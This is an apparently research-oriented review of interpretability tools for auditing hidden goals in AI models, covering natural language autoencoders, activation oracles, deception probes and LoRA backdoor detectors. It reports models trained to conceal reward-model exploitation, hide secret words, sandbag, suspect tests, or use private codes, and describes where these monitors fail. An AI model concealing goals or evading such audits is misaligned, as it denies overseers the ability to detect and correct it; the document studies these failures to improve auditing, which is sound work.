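The theorem is of limited use for interpretability. It assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the things in question, but people worry about concepts that let an AI predict better than we can. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a natural latent does not always exist. Even when Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, working out the translation may be impossible in practice, because the theorem sets no limit on the computation needed.

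It also gives little help with hidden goals. If the two observations are an agent's behaviour during an audit and after release, the agent's goal is a natural latent over them only if it can be inferred from either one alone. A deceptive agent behaves well during the audit, so its goal cannot be inferred from that behaviour and the redundancy condition fails. An auditor might do better by using two sets of activations as the observations, but would then have to show that the goal can be inferred from each.

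Wentworth and Lorell also give empirical reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Current networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and different networks seem to converge on similar representations. Researchers have since tested this last claim in detail.

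### How far representations converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper gave several reasons to expect convergence. For example, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. And if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.

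Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each one places close together. Suppose an image model places a picture of a golden retriever nearest to pictures of a Labrador, a wolf and a haystack. A language model that reads only the captions places the picture's caption nearest to the captions for the Labrador, the wolf and a tennis ball. The models share two of the three neighbours, so this item scores 0.67, and the overall score is the average over all items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

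On this measure, better language models were more similar to image models when compared on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

Several groups have since found that the agreement is real but narrower than the hypothesis suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. On some measures, longer activation vectors raise the score even for unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data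 produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences: local versus global, and neighbours versus distances. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links the two trees shared. This global measure also showed convergence after the same correction. But when they required the distances to agree as well, the convergence weakened at both the local and global scales.

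Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also argue that the collection is too small. With only 1,024 items, two models often choose the same neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the models choose their ten neighbours from 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organise the detail within each category differently.

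They also found that, among the newest language models, better models no longer agree more with image models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical problems, which have less to do with what pictures show.

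The models still share only a limited amount. Herbst and colleagues found scores a little above 0.3 for the best pairings of an image model with a language model, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Most of the agreement between images and text lay in about 100 dimensions, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models' activations. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, go further and argue that no linear map can align the two kinds of representation. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become.

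*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and that we can't infer that two models represent the same thing without an account of what fixes a representation's content. Similarly, two people could arrange the same books in almost the same order, one by date and the other by the author's age.

For premise 1, these results suggest that an AI and a person will probably share broad categories but may well differ over details. This is an extrapolation, because the 2026 tests compare networks with other networks, not with people. The details could matter a great deal for goals. The goal of helping a user and the goal of getting the user to report being helped would probably fall into the same broad category, but an auditor needs to tell them apart.

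### Neurons, and concepts missing from a list

Studies of individual neurons also provide evidence against premise 1. Cammarata found, as did Shone and Dunlap, that a neuron seldom does several unrelated things, which suggests that networks are tidier than most researchers had thought. If neurons were as mixed as researchers once believed, there would be no single concept to name.

But a neuron with exactly one function can still be foreign if people have never thought of that function. Better evidence of familiarity comes from Tigges and colleagues, whose short English descriptions distinguished random text from passages that made a neuron fire. However, random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires only on threats of legal action and its description says "angry text". The description would usually pass this test, because most random text isn't angry, but it would wrongly include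 angry reviews and exclude politely worded threats. Findings about neurons therefore count against the idea that networks are full of concepts people can't describe even roughly, but they don't show that the descriptions match exactly what makes the neurons fire.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test for signs that a network is using something absent from a given list of human concepts. It illustrates the test with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat. The traveller tracks the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. On a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both. The traveller has no concept of depth, but could notice that something unknown makes the two distances rise and fall together.

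Parisini and colleagues turn this into a rule about signs. If an unlabelled feature of the network is negatively related to two known concepts, the product of the two relations is positive, which implies that the known concepts should rise and fall together. If they are instead negatively related, the three relations conflict, and the list of known concepts is probably incomplete. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the measure based on this rule was significantly higher for the round one. It distinguished the two Earths only when the researchers weighted each direction by its effect on the network's prediction, and a plain geometric comparison did not.

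This method could alert an auditor to a missing concept before anyone has named it. But the missing concept in the example is depth, which people understand well. Showing that a concept is missing from the list doesn't establish that humans lack it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Under Premise 2, human readers can use only what someone has translated for them. The chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite is the best available test of this premise, because it tested whether people could learn machine concepts without having them put into words. The full results are in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

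The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They looked for a direction along which its activations scored at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse line. Many directions would meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They also reversed the condition to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids in its plans.

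They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were teachable and new. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some positions illustrating the concept and tested it on others. Before training, the earlier version had to agree with the teacher on fewer than 20 percent of best moves. This requirement removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

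Each of the four grandmasters then worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
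|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a study with four participants can't establish much more than that. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, or the grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves and begun to look for them. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a similar explanation by showing that training on random positions helped it much less, but they had no such control for the grandmasters.

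In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so the detour was worthwhile even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later in AlphaZero's calculation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

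Every part of this plan is familiar to chess players, who have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position and how freely it combines them. They describe the concept but warn that their description may be incomplete, and they acknowledge that it's not obvious exactly what the puzzles illustrating it have in common.

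If "translated" means put into words, premise 2 is probably false, because the grandmasters appear to have used something that nobody could describe properly. If it means turned into a concept that the person can apply, premise 2 is close to true by definition, but the translation can then consist of practice, without an accurate verbal description.

### Whether a learnable concept is foreign

Hewitt and colleagues describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". No human player seems to have had these concepts before the study, so they support the claim that networks use concepts people do not yet have. But they also count against the claim that people could never learn such concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) described AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp" in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the chess study.

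That conclusion covers only the concepts they tested. The researchers had kept concepts that another system could learn from a few examples, which may also be easier for people to learn. The learners ranked in the top 0.004 percent of players worldwide. If only a world champion can learn a concept, it is human-legible in the sense that some person can learn it, but it is little help to an auditor without that level of skill.

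A failed lesson also does not prove that a concept is unlearnable. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the thirteen concepts, but the puzzles may have been badly chosen or the time too short. A concept is learnable if even one person can learn it, so no number of failures would quite show that it is unlearnable. This makes it hard to test the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, roughly the conjecture that people can understand what matters in how networks work.

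If premise 1 means only that people do not yet have some of a network's concepts, human readers are limited by the time it takes to learn them. Each chess concept took twelve puzzles to teach, counting all three phases. Amodei reports 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. If only one in a thousand were foreign, teaching those 30,000 at the same rate would take 360,000 puzzles, each requiring long analysis by an expert. An auditor would need to know which few of the 30,000 are relevant to the system's goals before starting to learn any.

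## What is lost when activations are translated into words

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from worked puzzles, without an accurate description of those ideas. Auditors of language models usually work from descriptions, so they may lose information they need to infer a goal when an activation is translated into words (premise 3). Natural language autoencoders make some of this loss measurable, because one model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

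Information can be missing from the text because the activation didn't contain it, the translator left it out, or words can't express it. Only the last of these is a limit of language. A better translator could fix an omission, but no method can extract information that the activation doesn't contain.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with a language model, called the target, which they leave unchanged. They choose one of its layers and make two more copies of the model. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor,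 keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description and produces a guess at the original activation.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The squared distance, written ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, so each step adjusts its weights to move its output closer to h. Regression doesn't work for the verbalizer because its output is a series of separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller distance more likely.

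The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the average squared distance is 10 between activations and h̄, and 3 between activations and their reconstructions. The FVE is then 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. It would be 0 if every reconstruction were h̄, and 1 if every reconstruction were perfect.

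The score weights information by how far it moves the activation, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Suppose the topic of a conversation accounts for 9 of those 10 units and the model's goal for the remaining 1. A text that describes the topic perfectly but leaves out the goal scores 0.9, while one that perfectly describes only the goal scores 0.1. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the text contains 70 percent of what an auditor wants to know.

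This training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even meaningful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that plain copies of the target produced nonsense at first, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised the information a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This step alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

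The main training then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that starting style. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. The penalty is usually the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's current probability and q is its starting probability. If two tokens each started at 0.5 and are now at 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

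The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything more, the text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the text had captured something that affected what the model wrote. But the same text also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

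### Readable text and garbled text

In early experiments without the warm start, some pairs began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. This shows that a machine can recover information from text that no person can read. Training for reconstruction does not push the verbalizer toward English, so the warm start and the penalty have to keep the text readable.

The garbled pairs' rising score doesn't show that legibility was holding the method back, because those pairs began with nonsense and had a lot of room to improve. To find out how much legibility lowers the score, if at all, someone would have to compare the best scores of readable and garbled pairs after the same amount of training. Garbled text may also express familiar concepts. If "qx" came to stand for French, no outsider could read it, but the concept would still be a human one. These runs are therefore,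 at most, evidence about whether a reader needs human language, not about whether it needs human concepts.

Normal-looking English text could also contain a hidden message, which would be more worrying for an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. If the pair had been storing information in spelling, word order or unusual synonyms, these changes should have destroyed it. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

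These tests would miss a code that works through meaning. Suppose the pair had learned to use "Tuesday" to signal that the text is formal. A translator would write "mardi", and a reconstructor that can process French could still recover the formal tone. Another result is compatible with such a code. When the researchers rewrote the texts to remove contradictions, the FVE fell substantially. They expected a fall because the rewriting removes information, but the result still suggests that contradictory claims had been helping the reconstructor.

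The quality of the writing also declined steadily during training, though some of the decline may be avoidable. The verbalizer's reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was much better at the same FVE. Texts that support equally good reconstructions can evidently differ a lot in how easy they are to read.

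### An audit that found a motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the method helps to find a hidden goal. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

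An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to work out why the model behaved so oddly. It had to establish that the model had learned that its habits were documented errors of reward models, and not just report that it put chocolate in everything. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for something that brought out a habit, such as a recipe, and read the text translations of activations across the answer. Some described the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data had features for the separate biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

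Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the texts but no access to the model's training data succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without the texts, agents succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The texts helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

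This is good evidence against the claim that putting activations into words always hides goals. The verbalizer described in ordinary English a motive that the model had been trained to conceal, without being told what to look for. But the model had learned the motive from English documents, so words for it already existed. We can't infer from the audit how well the method would work on a goal that arose during training and that nobody had described.

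The comparison also doesn't show that words are better than features in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that in earlier work, auditing agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder in the new audit probably lacked a feature for the motive because it wasn't trained on that material. Agents that could search the documents did well without any interpretability tool, often by searching for "reward model".

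The verbalizer, by contrast, was indirectly linked to the documents, because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and its weights contained what that model had learned about the fictional study. It might have detected chocolate in an activation and filled in the rest from its weights. That is a problem if the auditor wants to know whether the misaligned model was representing the reward model when it added the chocolate. It is harmless if the auditor only wants to know whether the misaligned model has learned about these biases, since the verbalizer got that information from the misaligned model.

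### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation, because a text can let the reconstructor identify the right activation without correctly describing what that activation does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words, such as "unfortunately", that activate the state, and the second says that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the second part does improve the score, that is because it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not it is true.

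Researchers can test a description of an activation by changing the activation. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If their description of the feature had been wrong, they would probably have predicted a change that didn't happen.

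Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction, since deleting a single true claim from a text did more damage on average than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were about what the target had read, not what it was doing. They also point out that false claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, naming a Korean chronicle the passage never mentions would help more than naming something from another subject. This is what we would expect if the score rewards closeness. The proportion of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although a score that favoured truth should have reduced it.

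Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this worry on a publicly released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each trial compared the verbalizer's explanation of an activation with an alternative explanation. The reconstructor turned both into vectors, and the test recorded which vector was closer to the real activation. When the alternatives were explanations of other conversations, the original was closer in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then used another model to create alternatives by changing a single claim in the original, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original was closer than these only 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 47.1 to 72.8 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

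Judged by reconstruction error, an account with a false claim can look better than a true account that is worded differently. Changing one claim increased the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The result comes from one released pair and only 35 conversations, and Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. The changed claims concerned facts that can be checked by reading the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about plans or goals. The information may also be present in a form that distance doesn't capture. A simple classifier trained on the reconstructor's output scored 0.903 at distinguishing original explanations from superficially altered ones, compared with 0.533 for distance, where 0.5 is chance. Denamganaï had not yet tried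 the classifier on the false rivals.

Another experiment, by Zhang and Turner, supports the same conclusion. As Denamganaï describes it, they trained one pair with a normal warm start and another with a warm start made up of implausible claims. The two pairs had similar reconstruction scores, with a final FVE of 0.70 for the normal pair and 0.68 for the other, but an AI judge found 7.6 percent of the normal pair's claims plausible, compared with 0.7 percent of the other's.

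The problem is most serious for claims about what a model believes or wants, because there is usually no transcript to check them against. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was below 1 percent for real use of its chat service. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the figure fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the texts track some difference between tests and real use. They object that the activation might represent only that a prompt looks artificial, and the verbalizer might add the belief about being tested, which would produce the same figures.

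### Private codes

A jointly trained pair can also fail by developing a private code, in which words carry information beyond their ordinary meaning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in a small artificial setting, generating stories and marketplace scenes by filling in a template so that the true content of every activation was known exactly.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could form a code. For example, if the object in a story is a lamp but the verbalizer always writes "mirror", the reconstructor can learn to treat "mirror" as meaning lamp, and the reconstruction will be good even though the text is false. Dingeto's test changes one claim at a time. If the reconstruction gets worse, the reconstructor was relying on that claim, and if the claim was also false, the pair may be using it as a code.

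Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The share of claims that the reconstructor relied on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the text that contained codes, the share of claims that the reconstructor relied on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims, so it could evidently read English, but it had not learned codes such as "mirror" for lamp.

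A realistic model may be different. Denamganaï had an outside model reword 60 explanations from the released Qwen pair and measured how far each reconstruction moved, as a share of the distance to the explanation of an unrelated conversation. The median was 2.1 percent. Shuffling the words moved the reconstructions more, by 15.2 percent. So this reconstructor works almost as well on another model's wording as on that of the model it is paired with. However, 5 percent of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them. Like the French translation, rewording would also fail to expose a code based on meaning, because a paraphrase of "mirror" still refers to a mirror.

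When Dingeto applied the one-claim test to a released Qwen pair, the results suggested vagueness more than codes. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Still, the reconstruction seemed to depend mainly on the gist of the text. Dingeto also found that most of the specific facts were hard to read from the activation itself, which means that much of the loss happened before translation.

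A private code is a failure of legibility that can occur even when the concepts involved are familiar to humans. The lamp and the mirror in the example are both familiar, but an auditor who reads such a text is misled about something that one correct word would have conveyed.

### When a reader fails to name what it contains

Information that can be decoded from an activation isn't always verbalizable, where "verbalizable" means that some system can recover it from the activation as a correct statement in words. In Dingeto's marketplace scenes, a probe could recover the right answer for some blanks in the template from the activation 55 to 72 percent of the time. The texts stated it correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time, even though every possible answer was an ordinary word.

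Dingeto found a similar gap in Pythia-160M, an open language model, after training it to keep chosen words easy to decode. When a new verbalizer for this model stated that one of these words was in the text, it was right 44 to 63 percent of the time. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80 percent of the time. A larger reconstructor did not close the gap, and neither did rewarding the verbalizer directly for true statements. These results come from artificial templates and one very small model, mostly with a single training run for each condition, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a larger system.

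Another way to get words out of activations is to use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" An auditor can ask an oracle about a particular property, whereas a natural language autoencoder reports whatever helps the reconstruction. But the question also gives the oracle a hint from which to invent a plausible answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes hallucination and vagueness as important problems with current oracles. The paper's improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

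Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a stranger failure. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The five words were leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. They then trained an oracle on activations from each copy and asked it to name the secret word. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to be the best at finding "leaf". It was the worst:

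| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that were trained only on the game and gave helpful hints. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

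The oracles had not lost their general ability to read activations. When a single model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave a much higher probability to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. A probe could still recover the secret word from the oracle's own activations near the end of its processing, far more often than the 20 percent expected by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's special training from layers 18 to 23, it gave the secret word a higher probability again. The training had changed how the oracle turned its activations into an answer, but the word was still available inside it.

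The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout the oracle's training and was rarely the answer to a question. If so, an oracle would be more likely to miss a goal than most other things, because a goal that a model always has would be present in all of its activations. The experiment covers only one base model and five words in an artificial game, so it shows that this kind of failure can occur but not how common it is.

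Some verbalizers do much better on the same game. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied verbalizers made for four open models, without further training, to copies of those models that were each hiding the word moon, ship or snow. The secret word appeared in the texts at 14 to 27 percent of positions. At positions where the conversation was identical for all three copies, the right word appeared 12 to 25 percent of the time and one of the other copies' words at most 2.8 percent of the time, so the difference must have come from the activations and not from guesses based on the conversation.

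In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's and translated only the difference into words. This recovered the secret word for most of the copies. For hidden words, at least, an auditor may do better with a reader trained on the original model than with one trained on the suspect copy.

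### Whether words are the limit

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the most systematic account of why information is missing from the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked their scores on several auditing tasks during training. All the scores rose quickly in the first 100 steps, after which some kept rising and others levelled off or fell.

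When a score levels off early and no improvement to the method raises it, the activation may not contain the information. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this for one task, in which Qwen was given a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer marked and chose a wrong answer. The autoencoder's text had to reveal whether Qwen would have answered differently without the mark. An activation records what happened in one run, so it may contain little about what would have happened in another.

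Information can also be in a different activation from the one being examined. In the reward-model audit, texts for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the shared motive, while texts for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the motive. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, it became better at detecting secret words that were easier to find in the earlier layers. This kind of loss has nothing to do with language, since a probe applied only to the wrong layer would have had the same difficulty.

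Other scores suggest that the verbalizer is responsible for the loss. When Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately, the texts became better at mentioning a plausible solution method and then worse as training continued, even though the reconstructions were still improving. The same happened with texts meant to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that continued training replaces this information with other details that do more to reduce the distance. If so, training a verbalizer for longer could improve its reconstruction score but make it less useful to an auditor. Performance on secret words, by contrast, kept rising for most of the training, which suggests that the verbalizer still had more to learn.

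They also report a result that goes against premise 3. They asked Qwen to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen saw either the document itself or only descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question. Translation, though imperfect, brought out information that Qwen could not report when it had the document itself.

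The evidence that some content can't be put into words at all is much weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility with the example of a model that has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model might be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. But this would be a limit on what that model can report, since a researcher who found the trigger could probably write it down.

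To show that some content can't be put into words, researchers would need to find something in the activations that affects behaviour and that a non-verbal reader can detect reliably, but that neither a well-trained verbalizer nor a person can describe. None of these experiments found anything like that. The missing item was always something like the word "leaf", a fact about a marketplace or an author's age, and the researchers could tell that the text was incomplete only because they already had a word for what was missing. Experiments with known answers can show that a translator is bad, but they can't find content that has no name.

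The reconstructions miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance, and this remainder could include content that words can't express. It could just as well consist of exact wording, small numerical differences or facts the verbalizer had no room for. Content that words can't express has to mean content that no description of a usable length can express. Someone could write out every number in the activation, but nobody would learn a goal from reading thousands of numbers.

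## Machine readers that skip the verbal description

A reader that outputs a score, a vector or a changed set of weights never has to describe an activation, so it can't omit or invent details in a description. Premise 4 is the broader claim that a machine reader does not need to translate what it finds into human concepts. A reader that uses no words might still depend on human concepts, either through the labels people gave it for training or when someone works out what its output means.

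### Probes for deception

To train a probe for deception, someone must first supply labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, though an AI can do the labelling.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-4o had labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous ones. The probes therefore learned the human concept of deception as GPT-4o applied it to the clearer cases.

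The probe was trained on role-playing scenarios and tested on three other datasets. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Probes trained directly on these datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained information about deception, but the first probe had learned something specific to role-play.

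Verbal descriptions partly fixed this. Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. A language model described each direction from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well it would carry over to new situations. A probe restricted to the 19 directions with the highest ratings scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.662 on sandbagging. Words made a non-verbal reader more accurate here, which goes against the idea that they can only make a machine reader less accurate, though the study covers just one model and one training dataset.

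A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that used tools under pressure. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent and would still raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 neutral turns.

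The researchers replayed transcripts of the agent's work through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and these probes read GLM's activations rather than those of the agent, a Gemini model. The probes could therefore detect only what GLM picked up from the transcripts, and would miss any intention that left no trace there. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier lie detectors often fail on types of lie they were not built for, particularly when nobody could infer the lie from the transcript. Hidden goals are likely to produce such lies. Even with a perfect deception probe, an auditor would learn only whether a model was being deceptive, not what its goal was, because a model can deceive people in pursuit of almost any goal.

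### Classifiers that read weights

People often adapt an open model by keeping its original weights and adding a small correction, called a LoRA adapter. The new weights are W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices, r is their width and α controls the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but an adapter of width 16 needs only 128,000. People share adapters as files, and a malicious one could contain a backdoor.

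*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a classifier that uses statistics about the shape of an adapter's weights to label the adapter benign or poisoned. It separated the two perfectly on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, without running any of them. The researchers left attacks adapted to evade the detector for future work.

Another detector, from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), reduces each adapter to a single number. For a small Qwen model this takes less than a second, and the defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. But an unusual number shows only that something is odd about the adapter. The researchers had to test the model's behaviour to find out what it responds to.

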